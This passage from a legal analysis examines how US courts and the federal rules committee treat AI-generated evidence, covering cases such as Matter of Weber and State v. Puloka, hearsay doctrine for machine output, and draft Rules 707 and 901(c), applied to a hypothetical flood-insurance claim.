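A harder dispute concerns experts who use a language model as a measuring instrument. In July 2026, defendants in a San Francisco copyright case argued that a witness does not become an expert by asking ChatGPT whether an AI model had memorised certain works and repeating its answers, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that the following month, authors opposing a similar challenge there replied that their witness specialised in training and using these models, and that using one for testing was no ground for exclusion. These are the parties'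 arguments, not rulings. Under the logic of Rule 702, the specialist's knowledge of language models would help, but he would still need to show how often the model's judgements are right on this task.

### Three answers from Copilot

In Matter of Weber (2024), a beneficiary accused his aunt, the trustee, of keeping a house in the Bahamas that she should have sold. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 from a sale in 2004 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund, and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Ranson could not remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it arrived at an answer, and the judge tested the chatbot himself.

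In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court asked Copilot on a court computer to calculate the value of an investment and got $949,070.97. Two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3%, but Schopf thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He was right for this task, because the investment has one value once the fund, the dates and the treatment of dividends are fixed, and a spreadsheet returns that value every time. Variation would matter less in a paragraph of prose, which can be correct in several wordings. Three identical answers wouldn't have proved much, since all three could have been wrong.

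Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "you bet" and recommended a second opinion. He took its replies as a sign that the developers recognised the need for human supervision. This inference is the weakest part of his reasoning, because Copilot's description of itself is another unverified machine-generated claim.

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing. His definition of AI includes any computation that simulates human intelligence, which could cover much ordinary software. The ruling is a weaker precedent for exclusion than its reputation suggests, because Ranson's report was already in evidence and Schopf gave it no weight rather than excluding it. He also rejected the damages figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early. Other courts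 need not follow a county court that handles wills and trusts.

### A sharper video

In State v. Puloka, a Washington State murder case, a bystander's genuine iPhone video of about 10 seconds of a 2021 shooting was already in evidence. The defence also offered a version that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the prosecution's forensic analyst testified that the new version had 16 times as many pixels and that the tool had altered shapes and colours.

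Any enlargement adds pixels, so the number of pixels can't be the whole objection. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch explains that established forensic methods calculate each new pixel from the recorded ones using a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the calculation. A generative tool fills in what its training images make likely, so a crisp edge may be a guess. The videographer did not know whether the tool used generative AI or what videos it had been trained on.

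Under Frye, the judge had to decide whose acceptance counted. Commercial video producers use such tools, but the judge chose forensic video analysts as the relevant community, and they had not reviewed or accepted this tool and could not reproduce its results. The judge also excluded the video under Washington's version of Rule 403, which allows exclusion when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The jury saw the original footage and convicted Puloka in May 2024. The choice of community could decide the flood case too. The insurer would point to claims handlers who use the assistant every day, and the owner would point to people who make flood maps.

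### Access to the software

An opponent can hardly dispute a tool's reliability without a way to examine it. Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Some DNA samples, including those from the guns, were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if an unrelated person contributed instead. The results linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask.

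His lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder. Perlin called the code a trade secret. He also testified that a person could spend hours on a few dozen of its roughly 170,000 lines, according to the Associated Press (2021). The trial judge refused access.

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the New Jersey Appellate Division, reversed that decision. Perlin had taken part in the validation studies, and none of them independently tested whether the software correctly carried out its mathematical method. The court also had examples of problems that outside reviewers had found in other software, including significant errors in a breathalyser's code. A 2017 review found New York City's own DNA program unreliable after it had been used in thousands of prosecutions. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competing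 program. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software.

Under the ruling, a defendant facing novel DNA software can obtain the code, bug reports, change logs and testing records if he shows a particularised need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else relevant to the case. A protective order keeps the material away from competitors.

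The owner in the flood case could not rely directly on this ruling, because it concerns the rights of criminal defendants. She would also learn less from source code, because the program that runs a language model is fairly short and the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read line by line. The supplier's error reports and change logs would be more useful to her, and running other addresses through the same version of the model would help most.

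### Why a machine makes no "statement"

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a machine can't make one. The facts of Malia v. State Farm (2025), a Tennessee case, resemble those of the flood dispute. State Farm relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and real-world observations, and the policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. The federal judge rejected the objection, citing a consensus among appeal courts that "machine-generated data cannot be hearsay", as internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* reports.

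Some defendants have argued that the person behind the machine is the real speaker. In United States v. Washington (2007), the defendant said that a laboratory instrument's readings of drugs and alcohol in his blood were statements by the technicians. The Fourth Circuit disagreed because the technicians had no independent knowledge of what the blood contained and could only refer to the machine's data. By contrast, Andrea Roth's 2017 article *Machine Testimony*, which collects these cases, notes that Delaware's highest court treated MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay in 2008.

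The hearsay rule exists because jurors cannot easily tell whether an absent speaker was lying, unclear, forgetful or mistaken. A witness in court testifies under oath, in front of the jurors, and can be cross-examined. None of these safeguards works on the flood assistant. A lawyer could type questions into it, as Schopf did with Copilot, but the replies would be new text produced from new prompts, not a recollection of the search on 14 April. Machine output falls outside the hearsay rule because of the word "person" in a definition, not because anyone has found machines trustworthy.

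### People's statements inside an AI summary

The flood report draws on documents that people wrote. Its claim that an engineer placed the house inside the zone repeats the engineer's out-of-court statement, which does not become machine data when software passes it on. Rule 805 requires each layer of hearsay to fall within an exception. Under current law, the engineer and the county each add a layer, but the assistant does not.

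The county's pages may qualify under the exception for public records, unless the owner shows that they are untrustworthy. The engineer's letter is harder to admit, because the exception for business records might cover it if the engineer's firm routinely wrote and kept such letters, but probably not if the insurer commissioned it to fight this claim. The safe course is to call the engineer as a witness. The insurer can avoid the hearsay problem if it offers the report only to show what the handler had read when she refused the claim, because it would not then be relying on the report's truth. Rule 1002 is a separate obstacle to using the report as proof of what the county's page contained, because it ordinarily requires the document itself or an accurate copy, not a paraphrase.

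internetcases suggests that courts will distinguish output that a system creates by its own rules or statistical patterns from output that restates what a person told it. A September 2026 ruling in Tampa points the same way. A federal magistrate judge rejected a text message in translation because the translator had used AI and was himself the sender, and Mealey's' *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that the judge found the exhibit unauthenticated and hearsay.

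A language model's sentence does not always fit one side of this distinction. If the assistant took the date from its training data, the date may still have come from something a person wrote, but nobody could identify the writer or choose a hearsay exception. Summaries can also attribute words to people who never said them. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* reports that in Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center (2025), a federal court sanctioned a lawyer and the plaintiff over a filing with deposition quotations that generative AI had made up. A hearsay exception for the deposition would not have helped, because the quotations were not in it.

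### Roth: testing machines as sources

Roth argues that courts misdescribe much machine evidence by treating it as a physical object. Jurors can examine a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can't tell whether a DNA program's score is right by looking at it, so they have to decide whether to believe the source, much as they would a witness. Roth identifies "black box dangers" that correspond to the hearsay dangers. A machine's design may cause it to produce a falsehood, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse the facts wrongly. These dangers don't arise when a machine merely transmits a human message, or when a party offers the output for some purpose other than to prove that what it states is true.

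She does not think the programmer is the declarant, because a programmer has not observed the events the machine reports and often can't predict its output. An expert's doctoral supervisor also shapes the expert's opinions, but courts don't require the supervisor to testify before they hear the expert.

Roth also rejects a general exclusion of risky machines modeled on the hearsay rule. The hearsay rule depends on an oath, physical presence and cross-examination. It already excludes much useful evidence, and its exceptions rest largely on tradition. Courts also turned to machines partly because of human failings. Roth instead proposes safeguards including testing before use, access for opponents to try different inputs, disclosure of a machine's earlier output, jury warnings and, for some machines, required corroboration. Opponents could also use inconsistent output to attack a machine's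 credibility, which is close to what happened in Weber.

She warns that developers often validate tools under ideal conditions, while investigators use them on difficult samples. Similarly, the flood assistant's imagined success rate of 98 in 100 might come from addresses with old, settled maps. The weakness of her programme is its cost, since a homeowner with a modest claim is unlikely to pay an expert to test software, and a right of access is worth little to someone who can't use it. In a later essay (Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*), she extends this criticism to other sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including animals and people who made statements outside court.

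### Bellin: a hearsay rule for AI

Jeffrey Bellin sees a narrower gap. In the abstract that Legal Theory Blog reproduces, he accepts that existing rules already make experts show that their AI tools are reliable. The gap appears when an ordinary witness reports what an AI system "told" her. The hearsay rule would generally exclude the same statement if a person had made it. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence, so that the proponent would need an exception.

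The gap may not be as wide as he thinks. At the January 2026 hearing, Daniel Capra, the committee's Reporter, suggested that a judge could exclude a lay witness's AI evidence as unhelpful under Rule 701, which governs opinions from non-experts. Written testimony in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* cites a view that parties are unlikely to offer machine output without an expert at all. Neither answer is fully convincing. Rule 701 limits a witness's own opinions, and a police officer who repeats what was on his screen can say that he is not giving one. A party would also try a witness like the claims handler in the flood case first, since she charges no fee.

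The main objection to treating software as a speaker is that the hearsay exceptions were written for humans. Courts trust an "excited utterance", for example, because a startled person has little time to make something up, and the Haub Advocacy blog points out that AI systems don't get startled. If no exception could apply, Bellin's rule would become a ban, which he says he does not want. But some exceptions, such as those for business records and for directories that the public relies on, depend on how people make or use a record. A residual exception also covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A judge applying it to the assistant's sentence would probably ask how the system works and how often it errs, which are also questions under Rule 702.

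So the hearsay label would mostly change the default. AI output would be excluded unless the proponent proved the facts behind an exception by a preponderance of the evidence, instead of being admitted on the low standard for authenticity. That would be an improvement for the owner. Drafters would still have to decide which software counts as a speaker, including the old problem of how to distinguish a chatbot from a Google Earth tack. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to the legal scholars Cheng and Nunn, favours their alternative, a "process-based hearsay rule" under which opponents could examine a standardised process directly (*Beyond Cross-Examination*). This seems a better fit for software, because it gives the opponent something to inspect without treating the software as an absent witness. Draft Rule 707 would also close Bellin's gap.

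### Confronting a machine in criminal cases

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront "the witnesses against him". If someone does not testify at trial, prosecutors generally cannot use that person's testimonial statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless the person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs did not testify, and another analyst gave an opinion based on her notes and report. The Supreme Court held that when an expert conveys an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the statements were testimonial. The same reasoning should apply if an expert relies on an AI summary of a colleague's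 notes, because the opinion still depends on the truth of a person's statements. It would not apply to output that contains no human statement, such as the blood readings in Washington.

Roth would go further for accusatory software, especially proprietary programs built for litigation. She argues that such a program may be a "witness against" the defendant, since the state could otherwise replace a human accuser with a machine that nobody can question. Judges have objected that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) responds by identifying which forms of confrontation would be meaningful for different kinds of machines. For DNA software, the useful form is probably access to the code and its error records. Pickett obtained this access without a ruling that TrueAllele was a witness; the New Jersey court relied instead on due process and the trial judge's duty to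 test reliability.

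## Proposed Rule 707 on AI output offered without an expert

If the insurer in the flood case hires a hydrologist, Rule 702 requires it to prove that her method is reliable. If it instead has the claims handler show the jury the assistant's report, Rule 702 may not apply, because the handler gives no expert opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding the reliability requirement this way. The Committee published one version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but neither has become law.

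### A witness who pressed the button

A party can put AI output before a jury without an expert by calling a lay witness, or by filing a certificate under Rule 902(13) and calling nobody. The lay witness might be someone who ran a facial recognition search but, in the words of Furman's report, merely "pressed the button". In both cases, the opponent has no witness to question about how the system works.

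Judges have few other tools for excluding such evidence. Daniel Capra, the committee's Reporter, reviewed them in a memo in the agenda book for the committee's May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Under Rule 403, judges weigh an item's probative value against the risk of misleading the jury, but federal courts measure that value by assuming that the jury believes the evidence, as the Ninth Circuit did in Evans, the case of the Idaho birth certificate. The Justice Department also pointed to Rule 611(a), which gives judges control over how parties present evidence. When Capra collected the reported uses of that power in 2021, he found 25 kinds, such as letting jurors ask questions, but none was the exclusion of unreliable evidence.

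The argument that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that parties are exploiting it. The Justice Department counted "a handful of anecdotal cases" and some academic papers. One of Capra's examples is Gatlin v. Welle (2025), in which a man sued the St. Louis police after an erroneous facial recognition match led to his arrest and jailing. The case shows the danger of a bad match, but no prosecutor had offered the match to a jury. The AirTag evidence in Gafford did reach a jury through a lay witness, but few people would call an AirTag artificial intelligence.

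The best evidence comes from Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, who told the committee that defenders already see this kind of proof. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones. She said a plain copy may need no expert, but investigators who feed the copied data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships are producing an opinion. Defenders' experience carries some weight here because many rulings on trial evidence never appear in a published opinion.

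### The text of August 2025

The first sentence of the published rule applied to machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The second sentence exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", and the committee's note gave a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale as examples.

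The condition about Rule 702 largely determines what the proposed rule covers. The judge has to ask whether a person giving the same information on the witness stand would need to qualify as an expert. Someone who says that two photographs show the same face is giving an opinion, and a court may well require expertise for it. A dashcam video only records what happened, so the rule would not apply to it.

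Many commenters overlooked this condition. Some lawyers feared that the rule would cover faxes, emails and even their own letters to the committee. Capra replied that the rule would have had the same reach if the text had just said "evidence". He conceded that the exemption for simple instruments was probably unnecessary. Almost everyone who mentioned it found it vague, and a thermometer reading is not an expert opinion anyway.

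### The redraft of May 2026

Capra gave the committee three new versions. The strictest required an expert at the hearing before the judge and another opportunity to cross-examine an expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 a copy of Rule 702. Another required an expert only at the hearing. Members preferred a version that normally requires an expert but allows exceptions. It has five parts:

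- (a) The proponent must establish that the AI evidence meets Rule 702's four requirements (helpfulness, sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application), which the text now writes out in full.
- (b) The proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of everything except helpfulness.
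- (c) The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond.
- (d) The rule does not apply to facts open to judicial notice, which a judge accepts without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.
- (e) Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people set. The wording comes from a 2020 Act of Congress.

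Under (b), the other proof might be convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Andrea Roth, who proposed the original idea for the rule, reads the word "provide" as allowing an expert's affidavit, which parties already use at Daubert hearings. The expert only has to satisfy the judge, so the jury could still see the output with no witness to cross-examine. The draft note therefore suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make errors. In November 2025 the proposed warning was that jurors should not assume output is "reliable — or unreliable" because a machine produced it. The redraft dropped "or unreliable", so the warning now cautions only against assuming that the output is reliable.

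The notice provision responds to a complaint from the Justice Department, among others. Roth wants an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that he will need such evidence. Notice does not guarantee access to a system's code or test results. The committee leaves trade secrets to the civil and criminal procedure committees. For now, Capra relies on Grossman and Grimm's view that a party cannot use AI evidence while blocking all discovery about it.

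Capra's example for (d) is distances calculated by Google Maps, which courts already accept under judicial notice. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, considers judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies, while Roth expects courts to converge after a transition period. The draft is also inconsistent, because the text exempts facts that a judge may notice, while the note describes an exemption for AI processes whose reliability a judge may notice. A judge could accept one distance without accepting that Google Maps is always right.

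The definition in (e) matters more than Capra's account suggests, because replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" narrowed the rule from any software that did an expert's work to only software that counts as AI. Capra presents the change largely as a concession to the politics of rulemaking. Roth warned that the new label might leave out programs such as blood-alcohol software, although she agreed that the definition would settle the question. The definition is also broad enough that it arguably describes a thermostat, which makes decisions that influence a real environment, so only the Rule 702 condition excludes it.

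The New York City Bar Association's Federal Courts Committee proposed the phrase "machine-generated inferential evidence" to distinguish machines that infer from those that measure. This wording seems closer to the rule's purpose, because a jury has the same trouble evaluating a program's conclusion whether or not the program fits a statutory definition of AI.

### What a judge would examine

The draft note lists five matters that judges would usually consider:

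- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
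- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

A system has to be validated under conditions like those in the case because it can give the right answer for a bad reason. In a 2024 article quoted in Capra's memo, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe an image recognition system that seemed to identify horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in the corner of the horse pictures. Testing it on more pictures from the same source would have shown a low error rate, but a photograph of a horse without the tag would have exposed the flaw.

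The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the proponent has not proved the method reliable. It attributes this opacity to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", which is a poor description of a language model, with its billions of learned numbers that people cannot interpret. The proponent can overcome this problem if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show few errors.

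For a language model, nearly everything would depend on the studies. In a 2025 article that Capra also quotes, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney defend testing as a substitute for explanation. They repeat a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: would you rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of its safety, or a well-maintained one that has completed 100 flights? But Feigenson and Carney wrote that nobody yet appeared to have run tests on generative models that would satisfy Daubert.

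### Records kept, records deleted

Of the five items in the note, the one on records is closest to provenance, while most of the others concern the system in general. A validation study can support the claim that a method is reliable, but it cannot establish which documents the system received on a particular day or what it did with them. Both matter under the redraft, which requires that the evidence rest on sufficient facts and that the method have been reliably applied to the case. Showing this for a system that retrieves documents requires a retrieval log.

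The item has three parts, and they do different work:

1. What the system keeps determines whether a judge can check the answer at all. If the software stored only the final text, nobody can tell whether the model had the right page in front of it.
2. What the system deletes determines how far an opponent can trust what remains. A user might ask the same question six times and keep the answer she likes. A log of one run would then look complete, although the five discarded answers would be the most useful evidence against it. Automatic deletion is more innocent but can do as much harm, because a dispute may begin after the records have gone.
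3. To reproduce an output is to run the system again and get the same result. To audit it is to follow the recorded steps and check each one.

The New York City Bar asked whether courts would consider language models inherently unreliable because the same prompt does not always produce the same response. The note's wording, "reproduced or audited", suggests that an audit could be enough. This would be sensible, because repetition is a fair test for a calculation, as in Weber, but not for an assistant that searches live web pages.

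The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book shows that the wording on records came from a public comment by Robert Thies, a lawyer. It was the last entry in his list of information that a proponent should identify early, after entries that included the system's name and version, the data it received, the settings that affected its performance, who ran it and when, and any intermediate results. The committee took the last entry almost word for word and left out the earlier ones. This was an odd choice, because a judge can't do much with a log that doesn't identify the model or the question.

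Another lawyer, Joseph Zaki, also wanted judges to consider whether the proponent has tamper-evident records that would reveal missing or altered inputs, and whether outsiders can verify that the records are complete. He argued that without such records, a judge may have no practical way to evaluate the machine's inference. He has a point about the order of the questions, because it is hard to ask whether the assistant reasoned well from a page before somebody has established which page it saw.

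The redraft does not adopt Zaki's proposal, and the item on records remains one consideration in a note. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that opposed the published rule, complained that limiting language in a note cannot control the text. The same objection applies here, because a judge could admit output from a system that deletes all its records if she found the validation studies convincing enough. A party opposing the evidence would do better to rely on the text and argue that without records the proponent cannot show a reliable application to the case.

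### Why a certificate is not enough

A certificate under Rule 902(13) is one of the easiest ways to offer output without an expert, so the committee addressed it expressly. Under the draft note, a certificate can establish that the output is authentic, but the proponent must separately prove that it is reliable if it amounts to expert testimony.

Capra reads the note to the 2017 amendment to mean that the certificate establishes only that the output came from the computer. So an engineer's signed statement that a facial recognition program "produces an accurate result" would satisfy the authenticity rule for the printout, but it would not exempt the prosecutor from a hearing on the program's error rates, the faces in its training data, or whether it had been tested on images as blurry as the one in the case.

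Without Rule 707, the opponent may object that the AI output is unreliable, but if no expert testifies, she has trouble naming a rule that requires the proponent to prove its reliability.

### Objections and the committee's replies

Of the 59 written comments on Rule 707 that Capra summarised, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Other counts exceed 70, probably because they include comments on an unrelated amendment published at the same time.

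The Justice Department was the most influential opponent. It called the rule a "solution in search of a problem" that, by its own terms, would almost never apply, and it predicted disputes over vague wording. At the May meeting, Shapiro said that the department would prefer no Rule 707 at all and that trial judges can already require experts. *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), an article by the expert-referral service LexVisio, reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant.

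Capra accepts that the rule might rarely apply and regards this as its purpose. He compares it to a "Go Back" road sign, which should make a party turn round and hire an expert. Of the commenters who addressed whether the rule is premature, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 did not. Those counts don't show whether a rule is needed, and the department is right that nobody has produced many trial rulings. But rulemaking takes about three years, so a committee that waits for the rulings will be late.

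Other opponents thought the rule too weak. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, argued the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It wanted a higher standard than "more likely than not" for a computer's conclusion when no expert presents it. Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted a presumption that machine opinions are admissible only through an expert. Students at Syracuse University's law school feared a "low-friction pathway" for language model output.

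Roth and Capra have the stronger legal argument, because current rules already let a judge admit such output through a lay witness and Rule 707 would add a condition. But the critics may have been right about how lawyers would react. Many lawyers probably assume today that they need an expert, and a rule that opens with evidence offered "without an expert witness" could lead them to think they don't. Part (b) of the redraft addresses most of this concern by making an expert the norm in the text.

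The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar supported a rule but wanted an expert in every case. The ACLU was concerned about police officers who testify that they used a tool as they were trained to, without knowing how it works. It argued that documents can't replace the expert because they often come from the company that sells the tool. Capra worried that an absolute requirement would become outdated if other methods of verification improved. One commenter said that the platform he was developing could already verify its own output, and Capra noted the commenter's personal interest. The exception for "exceptional circumstances" is a compromise between the two positions. The rule would be safer if it required the alternative proof to come from somebody independent of the seller.

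Others wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said Rule 702's requirements do not easily fit AI tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar argument about training data, which Rule 702 does not mention.

Capra replied that courts already apply Rule 702 to AI when an expert relies on it. In Jackson v. NuVasive (2025), a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used software that scored the importance of patents. He could not explain how one tool calculated its scores, and he had no reason for weighting another tool's factors equally. The judge excluded the testimony. Under separate standards, a court might exclude a score offered through an expert but admit the same score offered without one. This is the strongest argument for using the same standard in both rules, and nobody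 in the published exchange answered it well.

The department noted that a hearing under Rule 707 would often be about a tool rather than one witness's opinion, so a ruling could influence many later cases. Parties would therefore choose their first case carefully. A prosecutor might seek approval of a facial recognition program in a case against a defendant who cannot afford an expert, then cite the ruling against defendants who can. But one well-argued hearing could make dozens of others unnecessary. Access for independent evaluators, the fourth item in the draft note, would reduce the risk of a poorly contested ruling.

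### Where the draft stands

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI evidence since 2023. On 2 May 2025 it voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to seek public comment on Rule 707, and it made that recommendation in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, agreed in June. The comment period ran from August to 16 February 2026, and 13 witnesses testified at hearings on 15 and 29 January.

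On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that the redraft differed enough from the published text to require another round of public comment. It put off that round, and members voted unanimously to take the redraft, together with a draft on deepfakes, to a conference of AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn. The Standing Committee therefore had no Rule 707 proposal to act on when it met in June.

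The committee scheduled the expert panels for its meeting on 15 October 2026, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, a summary of the official notice, places in Boston. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the purpose as evaluating first whether the two drafts are necessary, and then how to write them. In November, Law360 reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI project.

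The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Capra had calculated that a draft published in August 2026 could take effect on 1 December 2028. Since the committee let the August date pass, the earliest realistic effective date is 1 December 2029, and only if a new text comes out for comment in August 2027.

### The flood report under the redraft

Suppose the redraft were in force and the insurer offered the assistant's sentence, "the county map put the house in zone AE from 12 May 2024", through its claims handler. The assistant can make recommendations, so it probably meets the definition of AI. It is harder to say whether Rule 702 would apply to the sentence if a person testified to it.

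The sentence makes two claims, and Rule 707 may not apply to both. Determining whether a house is inside a flood map boundary may take a surveyor or an engineer. But a clerk could find the date on a county web page without special knowledge. If she testified to it, the owner would object that she was repeating the county's statement, not that she lacked expertise. A judge could reasonably apply Rule 707 to the zone but not to the date, which is the more disputed claim.

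No reliability rule would then test whether the assistant had read the page correctly. The hearsay rule would still apply to the county's own statement, and Rule 1002 would usually require the page itself, but neither tests how often the assistant gets dates wrong. This gap is larger than the committee's debate suggests, because much of what AI assistants do is find and restate facts. Capra lists AI summaries of voluminous evidence among the things courts will soon face, so he presumably expects Rule 707 to reach some of them, but the rule's text does not make this clear.

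The committee faced a version of this problem when three lawyers named Redgrave proposed banning AI output as expert testimony, with an exception for "ordinary fact evidence". Roth objected that the exception would swallow the rule. The redraft drops the exception, but its condition about Rule 702 could similarly exempt the output of an assistant that looks things up.

If the judge applied Rule 707 to the whole sentence, the insurer would have to meet all four requirements. It would have trouble showing helpfulness, because jurors can read a date on a county page for themselves. To show sufficient facts, it would need the log from 14 April to establish that the assistant had received both county pages. If the date came from the model's training instead, the citation would not satisfy this requirement.

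To show that the method is reliable, the insurer could offer the supplier's accuracy test, and the owner would ask who ran it. To show that the method was reliably applied, the insurer would again need the log, which records what the assistant searched for and which passages the model had when it wrote the sentence. If the supplier deletes logs after 30 days and the owner sued in June, the log would be gone unless the handler had saved it.

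The insurer would also ordinarily need an expert. An engineer from the supplier might be enough, perhaps by affidavit, but her fee could be a large part of a modest claim's value, which would lead the insurer to go back to a certified copy of the county's map. Capra wants his road sign to have this result, and it is clearly the right one in this case.

Rule 707 would not stop the handler from testifying that she relied on the report when she refused the claim, because nobody would be offering the report's conclusion as true. The owner could ask her whether she had opened the county's page before refusing the claim.

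## Proposed rules for evidence alleged to be an AI fabrication

Draft Rule 707 applies when both sides accept that a computer produced the evidence. A different dispute arises when one side offers an item as genuine and the other says generative AI made it. These disputes matter for machine-generated claims because an AI report is only as reliable as the documents it cites. If somebody had used a chatbot to write the engineer's letter in the flood case and signed it with a real engineer's name, the assistant could have retrieved and quoted it correctly, and the insurer would still have refused the claim partly because of a forgery.

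Capra (2024) described how a judge could admit a deepfake, a realistic AI fabrication, because Rule 901(a) requires so little proof of authenticity, and how jurors could then believe it because they can't tell it is fake. The rules committee has since drafted a Rule 901(c) to reduce this risk. In May 2026 it decided that an amendment was not warranted for now, but it kept working on the text so that a rule would be ready if needed.

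### The two steps of the draft

Under the text in Furman's report, the opponent must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", which means enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI made all or part of the item. If the opponent does so, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise, the proponent only has to meet the usual sufficiency standard.

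A judge could therefore find both that a reasonable jury might think a video is fake and that the video is probably real. The jury would then see the video, and the opponent could still argue that it was fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the judge first rules on whether the police coerced it and the defendant may argue coercion again to the jury.

The higher standard would matter most when a witness vouches for a recording. In Burnley v. Valentin (2026), a federal case in Virginia, the defendant claimed that an audio recording of a telephone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. That is enough under Rule 901(b)(1), but a good voice clone would fool such a witness. The draft note therefore says that a knowledgeable witness will not ordinarily meet the higher standard once the opponent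 has produced evidence of fakery.

The word "ordinarily" matters because the note's reasoning fits the maker of an item much less well than it fits people who recognise a face or a voice. If the engineer testifies that he inspected the house, wrote the letter and posted it, he is describing his own actions rather than recognising something, and a judge could reasonably find the letter authentic on his word alone.

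The draft would also apply to self-authenticating items under Rule 902, such as newspapers and official publications, and the county's web pages might be among them. If the owner had actual evidence that one of those pages was an AI fabrication, the insurer could not rebut it by pointing to the county's name at the top.

An opponent would have to give reasonable notice before trial unless excused by the court. At the May meeting, members agreed that notice should go to all other parties and need not be in writing. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants, who are unwilling to reveal their strategy, and that prosecutors would have to find an expert mid-trial. Capra replied that a bare accusation would not shift the burden, even if it came late. This answers only part of Shapiro's concern, because a defendant could also produce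 real evidence late.

### Why only generative AI?

The draft covers only fabrications by generative AI, which it defines as a system that imitates its input data to create synthetic content, including text. A forgery made by hand in a word processor would face only the ordinary standard. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor whose report persuaded the committee to use the narrower term, worried that "artificial intelligence" would also cover sharpened security footage or an automatic transcript. Capra added that other fakes are easier to detect.

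That argument is good for video but weak for letters. A forged letter written by a chatbot is not obviously harder to detect than one typed by a dishonest clerk, and both deceive the reader in the same way. Furman raised the possibility of covering every claim of fakery, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra had reservations because this would disrupt settled law, including the law on authenticating social media posts.

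Many honest people now draft letters with AI, so evidence that a chatbot wrote the engineer's sentences would do little to show whether he sent them. A judge would have to ask whether the letter is really his, and couldn't tell that from its style.

The owner could not use the draft rule against the assistant's report. Shapiro had asked whether a defendant might use the rule to exclude images that the government openly offers as AI-made. Capra said no, because nobody would be passing them off as something else. The same reasoning applies to a report that everyone knows a machine wrote, so the owner would have to challenge the letter instead.

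### What counts as a sign of fabrication

Shapiro also asked how an opponent could ever complete the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Furman had the opposite concern, that a defendant could complete it too easily by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Both could be right, depending on the item. Someone who appears in a recording can usually deny it under oath, but the homeowner has never met the engineer and so has no firsthand knowledge to testify about.

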